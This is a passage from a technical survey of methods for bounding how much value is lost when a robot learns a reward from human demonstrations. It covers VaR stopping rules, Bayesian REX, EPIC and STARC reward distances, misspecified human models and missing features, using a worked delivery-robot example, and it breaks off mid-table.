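How large a loss seems depends on what it is compared with. The delivery robot's loss of 0.14 from taking A instead of B was 40% of the gap between the best and worst routes. A route picked at random is worth 0.525 on average, so the same loss is 104% of the gap between the best route and a random pick, which makes A slightly worse than picking at random.

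Trinh and colleagues compared their VaR rule with two stopping rules borrowed from ordinary machine learning. One stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the VaR rule almost always stopped at a point where the true loss was below the threshold. The unchanged-policy rule made significantly more errors, because several uninformative demonstrations in a row also leave the policy unchanged. The held-out rule was about as accurate as the VaR rule but needed more demonstrations, since the robot cannot learn from the ones set aside.

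They also report that the Hoeffding bounds would need 1.6 million demonstrations (Abbeel and Ng) or 3.7 million (Syed and Schapire) to reach a threshold of 0.1. These figures match the Hoeffding formulas for a loss of 0.1 in raw reward, with four features and γ = 0.95, where values can reach 20. A normalised loss of 0.1 is usually much easier to reach, so the comparison overstates the advantage over the Hoeffding bounds, though that advantage is still large.

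Eleven people then taught the robot through an online interface, with the threshold at 0.3. On the grid, the VaR rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states, compared with 45% for the unchanged-policy rule and 64% for the held-out-set rule. In the driving task, the shares were 25%, 69% and 60%. The participants made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving ones, sometimes while following reward functions they had written themselves. They rated the policies from the VaR rule slightly higher than those from the other rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a simulation with deliberate errors, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

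A designer who applies the rule after every demonstration should use many posterior samples, because the 95% confidence about sampling error applies to each check separately. A robot that keeps checking until the bound is low enough will tend to stop when sampling error has made the bound too low.

The robot can also choose where to ask for a demonstration. Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed in 2018 that it should ask in the state where the VaR of its loss is highest, and Trinh and colleagues found that this reduced the number of states needed by about 13%. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this method can pick an unhelpful state, because the loss from a given starting state may come from a mistake much later on. For example, a delivery robot that always goes wrong at a fork would ask what to do at the start of the corridor, where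 there is only one sensible way to go.

The remedy in that paper is to ask questions where the answer is expected to be most informative about the robot's mistakes, and to stop when the posterior probability of losing ε or more is at most δ. This stopping condition is essentially the VaR rule with a raw loss instead of a normalised one. On random grids of 100 cells with two starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 questions and did better than the VaR-based questions. On smaller grids where the robot could start anywhere, the two did about equally well.

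The paper's proven limit on the average number of questions is too large to be useful in practice. For 100 cells, four actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, it is about 1.5 trillion.

### Learning from ranked videos

Every step of the random walk requires the best policy under a new reward. That is quick on a small grid and hopeless for a video game, where training a single policy takes hours. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the problem by changing the data. In their method, Bayesian REX, someone ranks recordings of play, and the likelihood concerns the rankings:

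P(recording j preferred to i) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)))

R(j) is the total reward in recording j, which the program can add up without planning anything. To make this faster still, the program first trains a neural network on the recordings to compress each screen into 64 numbers, then freezes the network and uses these numbers as features. It computes and stores each recording's feature totals once, and the recording's total reward is the weights times those totals. A laptop can then draw 100,000 rewards in about five minutes, while drawing one by the older method takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

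Unlike the VaR bound on loss, their bound is on the value of the robot's policy. They calculate that value, w·μ(robot), for each sampled weighting and report the 5th percentile as a probable lower bound. This doesn't show how much better another policy could have done, since calculating that would again require finding the best policy under every sampled reward.

They tested the lower bound on Atari games, using 12 recordings of mediocre play with the scores hidden. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, they evaluated four policies of increasing skill and one that did nothing. The idle policy scored nothing, but it had the highest average value under the posterior, 102.5 against 57.6 for the most skilled policy, so choosing by average alone would have selected it. It survived for nearly 100,000 steps, and the learned reward probably added a little for each one. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, while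 those of the other four policies ranged from 7.9 to 31.5.

The results for Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, were less reassuring. The best policy scored 401 points, but its floor was −370, far below the floor of 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball. None of the recordings had scored above 32, so the robot had no evidence of whether the human would like what happens at higher scores. Brown and colleagues added one recording of each policy, ranked correctly, and ran the inference again. The best policy's floor rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. A policy can therefore have a low floor simply because nobody has yet judged the things it does, and a few more rankings may be enough to show whether the human likes them.

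On small grids, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is feasible, it clearly did better than Bayesian REX with more than five optimal demonstrations, but Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were ranked and suboptimal.

### Faster approximations and their tails

Other researchers keep the demonstrations and replace the random walk with an approximation of the posterior, but an approximation may be overconfident. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this on 100 random grids by checking how often a 90% interval contained the true reward of a state. The intervals contained it 89% of the time for MCMC, 90% for their own method, QVIRL, and only 52% for AVRIL, an approximation from 2021.

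QVIRL is fast because it learns a distribution over Q-values instead of rewards. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole task, but the reward for an action is just its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The method can learn from raw game images, and it played Pong and Space Invaders about as well as a leading imitation method that produces no uncertainty estimate.

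A VaR bound depends on the tail of the posterior, though, where QVIRL is less accurate. Bajgar and colleagues had each method choose a policy to maximise its average return in the worst 10% of cases under its own posterior, then evaluated the policies under the MCMC posterior. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, the MCMC policy scored 62 in those cases and the QVIRL policy 50. They made these checks only on grids small enough for MCMC. In the larger environments there is no MCMC posterior to compare QVIRL's with, so there is less evidence to support a bound computed there.

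### What the stated confidence depends on

A 95% VaR bound holds with 95% probability only if the prior, the likelihood and the features are all correct. Drawing more posterior samples does not fix an error in any of them.

The prior matters most when demonstrations are few. If the designer of the delivery robot had given "clearance only" a prior probability of one half instead of one third, its posterior after one delivery would be 7.7% instead of 4%, and the 95% bound would rise from 0.09 to 0.80. A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem. With eight features, it gives only a 6% chance that one feature carries more than half of the total weight, and about a one in ten thousand chance that one carries more than 80%. Under this prior, it is therefore very unlikely from the start that a person's overriding concern is that the robot never hits anyone.

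Even with a good value of β, the likelihood will be wrong if people depart systematically from its formula. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated people who give rare accidents more weight than their probability warrants when they compare robots moving through crowds. In these preliminary experiments, a learner that assumed people average over outcomes had a substantially larger loss than one that modelled their attitude to risk. More data from such people would narrow the first learner's posterior without correcting it.

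Trinh and colleagues state that their method assumes the robot and the human use the same features. Bayesian REX instead assumes that the human's reward is a weighted sum of 64 numbers from a neural network.

Suppose the delivery robot has no measure of clearance and the human always takes B. On speed and battery alone, B beats A only if battery counts at least three times as much as speed, so the robot concludes that she cares mainly about battery. In truth, speed matters four times as much to her as battery. The robot cannot tell D from B, so as demonstrations accumulate, its bound on the loss from taking D approaches zero, which is as wrong as the worst-case bound was. The data do show that the robot's model is a poor fit. Under every weighting it considers, she should take D as often as B, so twenty choices of B in a row would have a probability below one in a million. But Bayes' rule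 only compares the candidate rewards with one another, so the posterior becomes more concentrated even though all of them fit badly.

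## Bounding the distance between the learned and the true reward

Each bound so far applies to one policy in one environment. A company that has learned a reward from deliveries in one building may want to reuse it in another, or with a stronger planner that finds new routes. The robot's policy then changes, and the old bound does not cover the new one. A bound on the distance between the learned and true rewards could carry over to the new policy or building, provided that a theorem connects this distance to value loss.

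### What the distance has to ignore

A reward and its double lead to the same choices, and so do a reward and a version of it with potential shaping. A useful distance should therefore be zero in both cases. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built one with this property, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes three steps:

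1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping that adds to the reward for entering s′ takes the same amount from the average reward for leaving it, so the two changes cancel.
2. Draw transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale.
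3. Report √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), the 2023 family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, has the same outline but uses the environment's transition probabilities:

1. Replace the reward for each action with E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where V(s) is the value of following some fixed policy from s, such as acting at random. The result is how much better it is to take action a once than to follow the fixed policy throughout.
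2. Divide by a measure of size, such as the difference in value between the best and the worst policy.
3. Measure an ordinary distance between the two results, such as the largest difference in any entry.

The average over next states matters in the earlier example of a door that leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of +100 and −100 for the rooms rank all policies exactly as rewards of zero for both do, so the STARC distance between the two reward functions is zero, whereas EPIC treats them as different. But a STARC distance applies to only one environment, so the designer has to recompute it if the door's probabilities change.

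### From distance to value loss

Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance d,

true value of π₁ − true value of π₂ ≤ U × (best true value − worst true value) × d

The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC but not on the rewards. If π₁ is the best policy under the true reward and π₂ is the best under the learned reward, the left side is the value loss. A second theorem gives a lower bound: there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (best − worst) × d, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for every switch that the learned reward approves to be safe. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

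The example has only four routes, so everything can be computed. For a single choice, the first step subtracts the average worth of the four routes from each route's worth. The second step divides the results by the difference in worth between the best and worst routes, which is 0.35 under the true weights. This gives true scores of −0.01, 0.39, 0.24 and −0.61 for routes A to D. The learned weights (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) give −0.11, 0.34, 0.39 and −0.61. The largest difference between the true and learned scores is 0.14, for route C.

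Here U is 2 because the learned reward can underrate one policy by d and overrate the other by d. The loss is therefore at most 2 × 0.35 × 0.144 = 0.10.

| Learned weights | Robot takes | Its loss | STARC distance | Bound | Worst switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.05, 0.6 | C | 0.05 | 0.144 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| One third each | B | 0 | 0.421 | 0.295 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | B | 0 | 0.648 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

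The last column gives the largest true loss from any switch that the learned reward approves, including switches to mixtures of routes. The two weightings that pick the right route have the larger distances because they would do worse on other choices. With equal weights, for example, the robot is indifferent between C, which has a true value of 0.61, and a mixture of B on two deliveries out of seven and D on the other five, which has a true value of 0.41. The bound in the last row is uninformative because it exceeds 0.35, the largest possible loss.

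In tasks with many steps, errors add up. With the same choices of size and distance, the proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the range then requires a distance of 0.005 or less.

EPIC has an upper bound too, but a looser one. Gleave and colleagues prove that the value loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs under the coverage distribution. If that distribution is uniform over all conceivable transitions in a grid of 81 cells with four actions, K can be as high as 26,244, and with γ = 0.9 the bound multiplies the distance by about 4.2 million. If each action has only one outcome, only 324 transitions are possible, and covering just those reduces the multiplier to about 52,000.

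Skalse and colleagues also object that ‖R‖₂ can be huge while the best and worst policies are almost equally good, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ may be most of the difference between those policies. EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss, and Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could give one for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies get the same return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no loss.

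### Measuring the distance without the true reward

Computing either distance requires the true reward, which the designer doesn't have outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a careful reference reward once, from expensive human data, and comparing each learned reward with it. The distance from the learned reward to the true one is at most its distance to the reference plus the distance from the reference to the true reward. The designer still needs evidence about that second distance. A designer with a posterior could instead compute the distance from the learned reward to each reward sampled from it and report a high percentile, but this percentile would depend on the same prior, likelihood and features as the VaR bound.

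In the 2023 experiments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards on random tasks with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for the matching version of STARC and 0.87 for a variant that adds up absolute differences. They also estimated STARC distances by sampling for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. For a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, the estimate was 0.90 when the distance should have been 0. For the exact opposite of the true reward, it was 1.71 when the distance should have been 2. The estimates put the test rewards in the expected order, so they can help to rank candidates, but they are too inaccurate to use as d in the theorem.

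The choice of transitions can cause more error than noise. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
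| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on Mirage fails badly, but neither random moves nor the expert's moves reveal this on their own. On random moves, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than either learned reward does, because random moves rarely reach the remote spot. On the expert's moves, its distance is only 0.00005. The mixture reveals the problem because the expert's moves get past the wall and the random moves then stray from the expert's path.

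The same maze shows that a learned reward can be poor even when the policy trained with it performs well. Adversarial IRL trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, and in two versions the policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the two learned rewards, those policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards' EPIC distances from the true reward, 0.57 and 0.78 on random moves, had already indicated a problem.

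### When a small training error leads to a large loss

Most developers check a learned reward by its average error on held-out data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently small average error guarantees a small loss, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which the loss can be large.

The guarantee depends on coverage. Suppose every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction p of the data. An average error of ε then allows an error of at most ε/p on any single pair. Errors of that size, added up over time and counted once for each of two policies, limit the loss to

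2ε / (p(1 − γ))

With 324 pairs, evenly spread data and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 6,480ε. Values can reach 10, and to guarantee a loss below 1, the average error ε must be below about 0.00015. Uneven data make p smaller, so the error must be even lower.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's data come from the slightly unreliable human, who takes route D on 1.6% of deliveries. The learned reward is exactly right for A, B and C but rates D at 1.0 instead of 0.31. Its average error on her data is 0.69 × 0.016 = 0.011, because she rarely takes D. But the robot optimises this reward, so it takes D every time and loses 0.35, the largest loss possible.

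A common safeguard is to penalise the robot for departing from the behaviour in the data, but Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist even then. In the example, a standard penalty of this type makes the robot take each route with probability proportional to the human's frequency times exp(learned worth/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the robot takes D on 39% of deliveries and loses 0.15 on average, whereas it would have lost 0.04 if it had imitated the human. A larger λ would help, but the robot would learn less from the reward.

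### Taking a reward to a new environment

A learned reward can fit everything the human did and still fail once the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the standard models of human behaviour can guarantee the correct optimal policies after an arbitrary change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, even with unlimited data and a correct model. Changing where the robot starts does not cause this failure.

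Observing the human in several environments removes some of this ambiguity. When the two rooms are equally likely, the robot can learn only the average of their rewards, x and y, from her behaviour at the door. Suppose that average is 0. If she also acts at odds of 60–40 and values the door at 20, the robot has two equations, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 20, so x must be 100 and y must be −100. The odds need to differ enough between environments because the robot estimates x − y by dividing the change in the door's value by the change in the odds. An error in the change in value is therefore multiplied by 10 when the odds move from 50% to 60%, and by 100 when they move from 50% to 51%.

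When the human's time is the main constraint, it matters which environments she demonstrates in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the robot chooses them from a fixed list. It first asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. After that, it picks each time the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

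They prove that after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in the worst of the listed environments is of the order of

d⋆ d_U / (nm)

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in the reward that the environments reveal between them, and d⋆ is a similar number that grows when the human's feature totals are noisy. The theorem needs a warm-up that takes up at most half the budget and rounds that aren't too large. Halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas the Hoeffding bounds need four times as many. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a robot that keeps going through the list in turn, their analysis guarantees only a loss that grows with the number of environments.

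For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. Only a better list reduces this term, no matter how many demonstrations are added.

Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. When the training environments differed from one another in irregular ways, the worst loss was 0.24 for a robot that had seen only one of them, 0.20 for one that took them in turn and 0.14 for their two-phase method. Actively choosing environments from the start, which has no guarantee, did slightly better, at 0.13. In a set of 100 small mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which the human couldn't reach any goal, where her aimless walking showed that the ordinary cells were all worth the same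 to her.

Villin and colleagues state that all the results still hold when the human departs from the assumed model, for instance because the robot has her rationality parameter wrong, but with an additional error proportional to her suboptimality. A designer would have to estimate that suboptimality separately, since more demonstrations from the same person don't reduce it.

These results don't give a designer a number to put in a safety report. The length of the warm-up depends on the unknown true reward, and the researchers simply set it to a third of the budget. Their measure of value also includes a bonus for random behaviour, so the loss they bound isn't quite the value loss. The tests used small simulated environments in which the human followed the model exactly.

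### How wrong the model of the human may be

Skalse and Abate ask what happens when people don't follow the robot's model. Let f be the model, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and let g be the rule that people actually follow. With unlimited data, the robot settles on some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if

- f, when correct, identifies the reward up to differences that don't matter;
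- f differs from g but can produce every behaviour that g produces;
- f(R̂) = g(R) always implies that R̂ and R are equivalent.

The learned and true rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Whether they count as equivalent depends heavily on which of these the designer needs.

| Model of the human | Errors it tolerates: same best policies | Errors it tolerates: same ranking of all policies |
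|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; ambiguous even if correct |
| Boltzmann | Any human who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model is the formula with β from the earlier sections. The maximum-causal-entropy model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping their actions random, and that they account for their own future randomness when they plan.

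The Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of misspecification when only the best policy matters. Suppose the human takes B on 50% of deliveries, A on 30%, C on 15% and D on 5%, because habit draws her to A. With β = 10, the robot infers weights of about (0.42, 0.13, 0.33), under which B is still the best route. But it also wrongly infers that A is better than C, so when B closes, it takes A and loses 0.09. The stricter column therefore applies if the learned reward will be reused elsewhere, and by that standard the model tolerates almost no misspecification.

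No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor, which designers often choose rather arbitrarily. Suppose the human's γ is 0.9 and she takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in ten steps, which is worth 0.70 to her now. A robot that assumes γ = 0.99 infers that the later reward is at most 1.11. If the robot must then choose between 1.2 now and that later reward in three steps, it takes the 1.2, although the other option is worth 1.46 to her. Most of these results still hold when the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features, though Skalse and Abate note that a narrow enough restriction can remove the counterexamples.

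These results classify two rewards only as equivalent or not equivalent. Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to do only slight damage, but left the question open. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error and finds that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

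### Why a wrong β can be harmless or dangerous

The tolerance for a wrong β seems to contradict the earlier result that a β of 50 made the VaR bound far too low. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) help to resolve this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* by proving that a robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, if it relies on the maximum-likelihood weights, the ones that make the observed choices most probable. The robot can infer only the product of β and the weights from those choices, so if it assumes twice the true β, it estimates weights half as large, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

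The bound is sensitive to β because a higher β makes the posterior more concentrated. A designer therefore needs to choose β carefully when stating how much the human could lose, even though choosing what the robot does doesn't require the same care.

Fixing the scale of the weights also weakens the invariance, because the estimate can no longer shrink to compensate for a wrong β. Suppose the human's β is 10, the robot assumes 50, and its weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. With unlimited data, its estimate converges to about (0.48, 0, 0.52) instead of the true weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The robot still ranks the four routes correctly, but it gives battery no weight.

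### Small errors that ruin the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an adversary can choose small biases in behaviour that make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. It also identifies assumptions under which this error grows only linearly with the error in the human model.

A small bias can cause a large error in the learned reward when it affects a rare choice. The human takes D on 1.6% of deliveries, from which a robot with β = 10 infers that B is worth 0.35 more than D. Suppose a bias makes her avoid D almost completely, taking it once in 100,000 deliveries, while the other routes stay in the same proportions to one another. This changes fewer than two deliveries in a hundred, but the robot uses the logarithm of the odds, so it now infers that B is worth 1.09 more than D. The weights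 that fit are about (1.92, −0.63, 1.56). The weight on battery is now negative, so the robot infers that she likes to waste it. The error grows without limit as D becomes rarer.

The linear bound rules this out by assuming that the likelihood has enough curvature. More precisely, the average log-probability of her actions, as a function of the weights, must be strongly concave: at a distance Δ from its peak it has fallen by at least (c/2)Δ², for some fixed c > 0. The argument then takes three steps:

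1. The robot's estimate is the peak, so the true weights lie at some distance Δ from it and fit worse by at least (c/2)Δ².
2. No weights in the model can fit her behaviour better than the actual probabilities of her actions do. The amount by which the true weights fall short of the estimate is therefore at most the amount by which they fall short of those actual probabilities.
3. This second amount is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between her real behaviour and the model's prediction, a standard measure of how wrong the model is. So Δ² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

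The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the distance requires a model four times as accurate. In the quirk example, the KL divergence is only 0.016 but the squared error is about 3.95, so c can't be more than 0.008. The likelihood there is nearly flat in one direction. A designer can look for directions like this before trusting the estimate. Such directions tend to appear where the human hardly ever chooses one of the options.

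Even this badly wrong reward ranks the four routes correctly, so the robot loses no value until it has to choose among other routes. For the same reason, the extra term from Villin and colleagues, which is proportional to the human's suboptimality, is compatible with an unlimited error in the reward. Their term limits the loss in value, and an error in a direction that doesn't affect any choice in the environment causes no loss there.

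When the human departs from the model, she may be responding to a feature that the robot lacks rather than making a mistake. In that case, a better theory of her errors wouldn't help.

### Doing without a formula for mistakes

The designer can also avoid the formula by stating only an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each limit is a linear condition on the reward, and the robot keeps the rewards that meet all of them.

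Suppose two people make deliveries. One always takes route C, which the designer knows loses at most 0.05 in reward, and the other always takes route A, which loses at most 0.14. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, the first limit requires a clearance weight of at least 0.5. The second requires the speed weight to be no more than 0.1 below the clearance weight. The weightings that meet both conditions form a small triangle with corners at (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.45, 0, 0.55). Route B is best under all of them, so the robot learns to take B although neither person did.

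The paper proves two general versions of this. The first bounds the remaining error by the distance between optimal behaviour and the nearest mixture of the demonstrators, plus that mixture's declared limit. The second requires no demonstrator near the optimum, only enough variety among them for every seriously wrong reward to be excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit. The paper also constructs cases in which two methods that fit a single probability model to everyone's data, a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method, keep an error above a fixed constant however small the bound for the paper's own method becomes.

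The paper defines a surviving reward's error as how much the policy that is best under the true reward would lose under the surviving one. The human cares instead about how much the robot's policy loses under her true reward. A constant reward has zero error by this definition, so the algorithm needs its extra rule for selecting a reward.

The declared limits also have to be right. If the designer sets the second person's limit at 0.10 instead of 0.14, only the weighting (0.5, 0, 0.5) remains. The true weights are excluded, and the designer cannot detect the mistake from the result. A limit of 0.05 leaves no weighting, so the designer would at least notice an error. Overstating a limit is safer because it keeps the true reward in the set, but the set grows, and so does the largest loss it allows.

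## Computing what a missing feature can cost

Without its measure of clearance, the delivery robot cannot tell route D from route B. Its worst-case bound on the loss from taking D is therefore zero, and its Bayesian bound approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. But if the robot takes D, the human loses 0.35, the difference between the best route and the worst.

The robot can also come to prefer D to the other open routes. After enough demonstrations of B, it puts almost all the weight on battery. If B then closes, D scores 0.7, A 0.6 and C 0.3, so the robot confidently takes D. C is the best open route for her, so she loses 0.30 even though the robot's 95% VaR is close to zero.

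No weighting of speed and battery reproduces the true reward here, so a bound needs an extra term for whatever the features leave out. Research on wrong models of human behaviour doesn't cover this case. Skalse and Abate assume in their sensitivity analysis that the true reward is among those the robot considers, and study what happens if the robot misunderstands how the human chooses.

### When the features are almost enough

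Suppose the human's true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features plus a remainder e(s) that is never larger than ε in size:

R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), with |e(s)| ≤ ε in every state

The robot's true shortfall against the human then has three parts:

shortfall = w·d + E[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | human] − E[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | robot]

The earlier bounds limit the first part, where d is the feature gap. Each of the other two is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ) in size. In the worst case the remainder favours the human's states and counts against the robot's, so the two add up:

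shortfall ≤ w·d + 2ε/(1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng mention this result briefly. They state that the robot does worse than the human by at most a multiple of the largest remainder, but they don't give the multiple. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.2 in a task where values can reach 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it is at most 2 in a task where values can reach 100. Both bounds are 2% of the largest possible value, which is twice ε.

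Any score based on speed and battery is the same for routes B and D, which are worth 0.66 and 0.31, so it must miss at least one of them by 0.175 or more. The designer can add a constant to the score without changing the robot's choice, since that raises every route equally. A constant of 0.485 with no weight on either feature is within 0.175 of the worth of all four routes. Each route is a single choice, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out and the bound is 2 × 0.175 = 0.35, which is exactly what the human loses when the robot takes D.

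The 0.175 comes from the score that best approximates the true reward, but the robot may learn a different score. If the robot matches the human's features, the bound on the shortfall still holds, because the robot and the human then score the same under every weighting, including the best one. The bound is not guaranteed for a robot that optimises its learned reward. If that robot has put all the weight on battery, its score differs from the true worth of some routes by 0.35 even after adding the best constant, and the bound on its value loss is 0.70.

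A designer who doesn't know ε may still be able to bound the weight of the missing features. If a missing feature lies between 0 and 1 and has weight m, subtracting the best constant from its contribution to the reward leaves a remainder of at most |m|/2, so the extra loss is at most |m|/(1 − γ). For clearance, with a weight of 0.5 and a single choice, the bound is 0.5. If the designer can argue that the missing features carry at most 5% of the total weight, the extra loss is at most 0.5 when γ = 0.9.

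The remainder can be much smaller if the robot's features predict the missing one. If clearance were always 1 minus speed, a lower weight on speed would account for it exactly and ε would be zero. That relationship can fail when the environment changes, such as when the building gets a wide corridor where the robot can go fast and still keep its distance.

The limit ε must hold in every state the robot might reach, including states the human avoids, where the designer can learn little about ε from demonstrations.

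### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues give a bound that also covers a robot whose features distort the human's or merge several of them into one. They write the features the robot observes as Aφ(s), where φ(s) lists the human's features and A is a matrix. If the robot is missing only clearance, A keeps the first two entries of φ(s) and deletes the third.

Some changes in the human's features leave everything the robot observes unchanged. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, and together they form the kernel of A. For the robot without clearance, the kernel contains every change in clearance alone. The teaching risk ρ is the most that a change of length 1 in the kernel can matter to the human:

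ρ = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1

Here the weights w have Euclidean length 1. The maximum is also the length of the part of w in the kernel, so ρ ranges from 0, when the robot's features capture everything she cares about, to 1, when they capture none of it. For a robot that lacks the clearance feature, ρ is the clearance weight divided by the length of the unnormalized weight vector, which is 0.5/0.648 = 0.77.

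A robot that records only the sum of battery and clearance has a lower risk, 0.44. Its kernel contains the direction (0, 1, −1)/√2, along which one of the two features rises by as much as the other falls. Under the true weights, a change of length 1 in this direction changes her reward by 0.4/√2 = 0.28, and dividing by 0.648 gives the risk.

Haug and colleagues then prove that if the robot matches the human to within ε in its own features, so that ‖Aμ(human) − Aμ(robot)‖₂ < ε, its true performance satisfies

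|w·μ(human) − w·μ(robot)| < ε/σ + ρ × diameter

The diameter is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, measured in all the human's features. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a vector perpendicular to its kernel. The ε here is a mismatch that the robot can measure, unlike the ε in the previous bound. The proof goes as follows:

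1. Let d = μ(human) − μ(robot), and split it into a part v in the kernel and a part u perpendicular to it.
2. Since Av = 0, the robot observes only Au, whose length is less than ε. By the definition of σ, u itself is shorter than ε/σ.
3. The weights have length 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits |w·u| to less than ε/σ.
4. By the definition of the teaching risk, |w·v| is at most ρ times the length of v. That length is at most the length of d, which is at most the diameter.
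5. Adding the limits on |w·u| and |w·v| gives the theorem.

The term ε/σ covers errors in features the robot has. If A only deletes features, σ is 1 and the term is ε. If the robot also records battery at a hundredth of its proper scale, σ is 0.01, because a mismatch of 0.001 in the robot's units could be a real mismatch of 0.1. More demonstrations and more computation can shrink this term.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, criticise Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for unrealistically requiring precise knowledge of the features, including their correct scales. Their own method adjusts the reward until the resulting policy picks the same actions as the human. It uses a type of gradient that, with very small steps, follows the same path however the designer scales the features. In two artificial tasks, the method was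 more reliable and efficient than some earlier ones. But rescaling the features can't make up for one that the robot doesn't have.

The term ρ × diameter accounts for what the robot cannot observe, and it stays the same no matter how closely the robot matches the human. If there are k features, each between 0 and 1, the diameter is at most √k/(1 − γ).

The diameter of the set of four routes is 1.149, the distance between C and D. The bound for a robot that lacks the clearance feature is therefore 0.77 × 1.149 = 0.89 in units where the weights have length 1. In the original units it is 0.5 × 1.149 = 0.574, which is more than the whole range of route values. The table shows the same calculation for the other two features. In each case the human takes B and the robot matches her exactly on its remaining features.

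| Missing feature | Teaching risk | Bound on the loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.15 | 0.115 | 0 |
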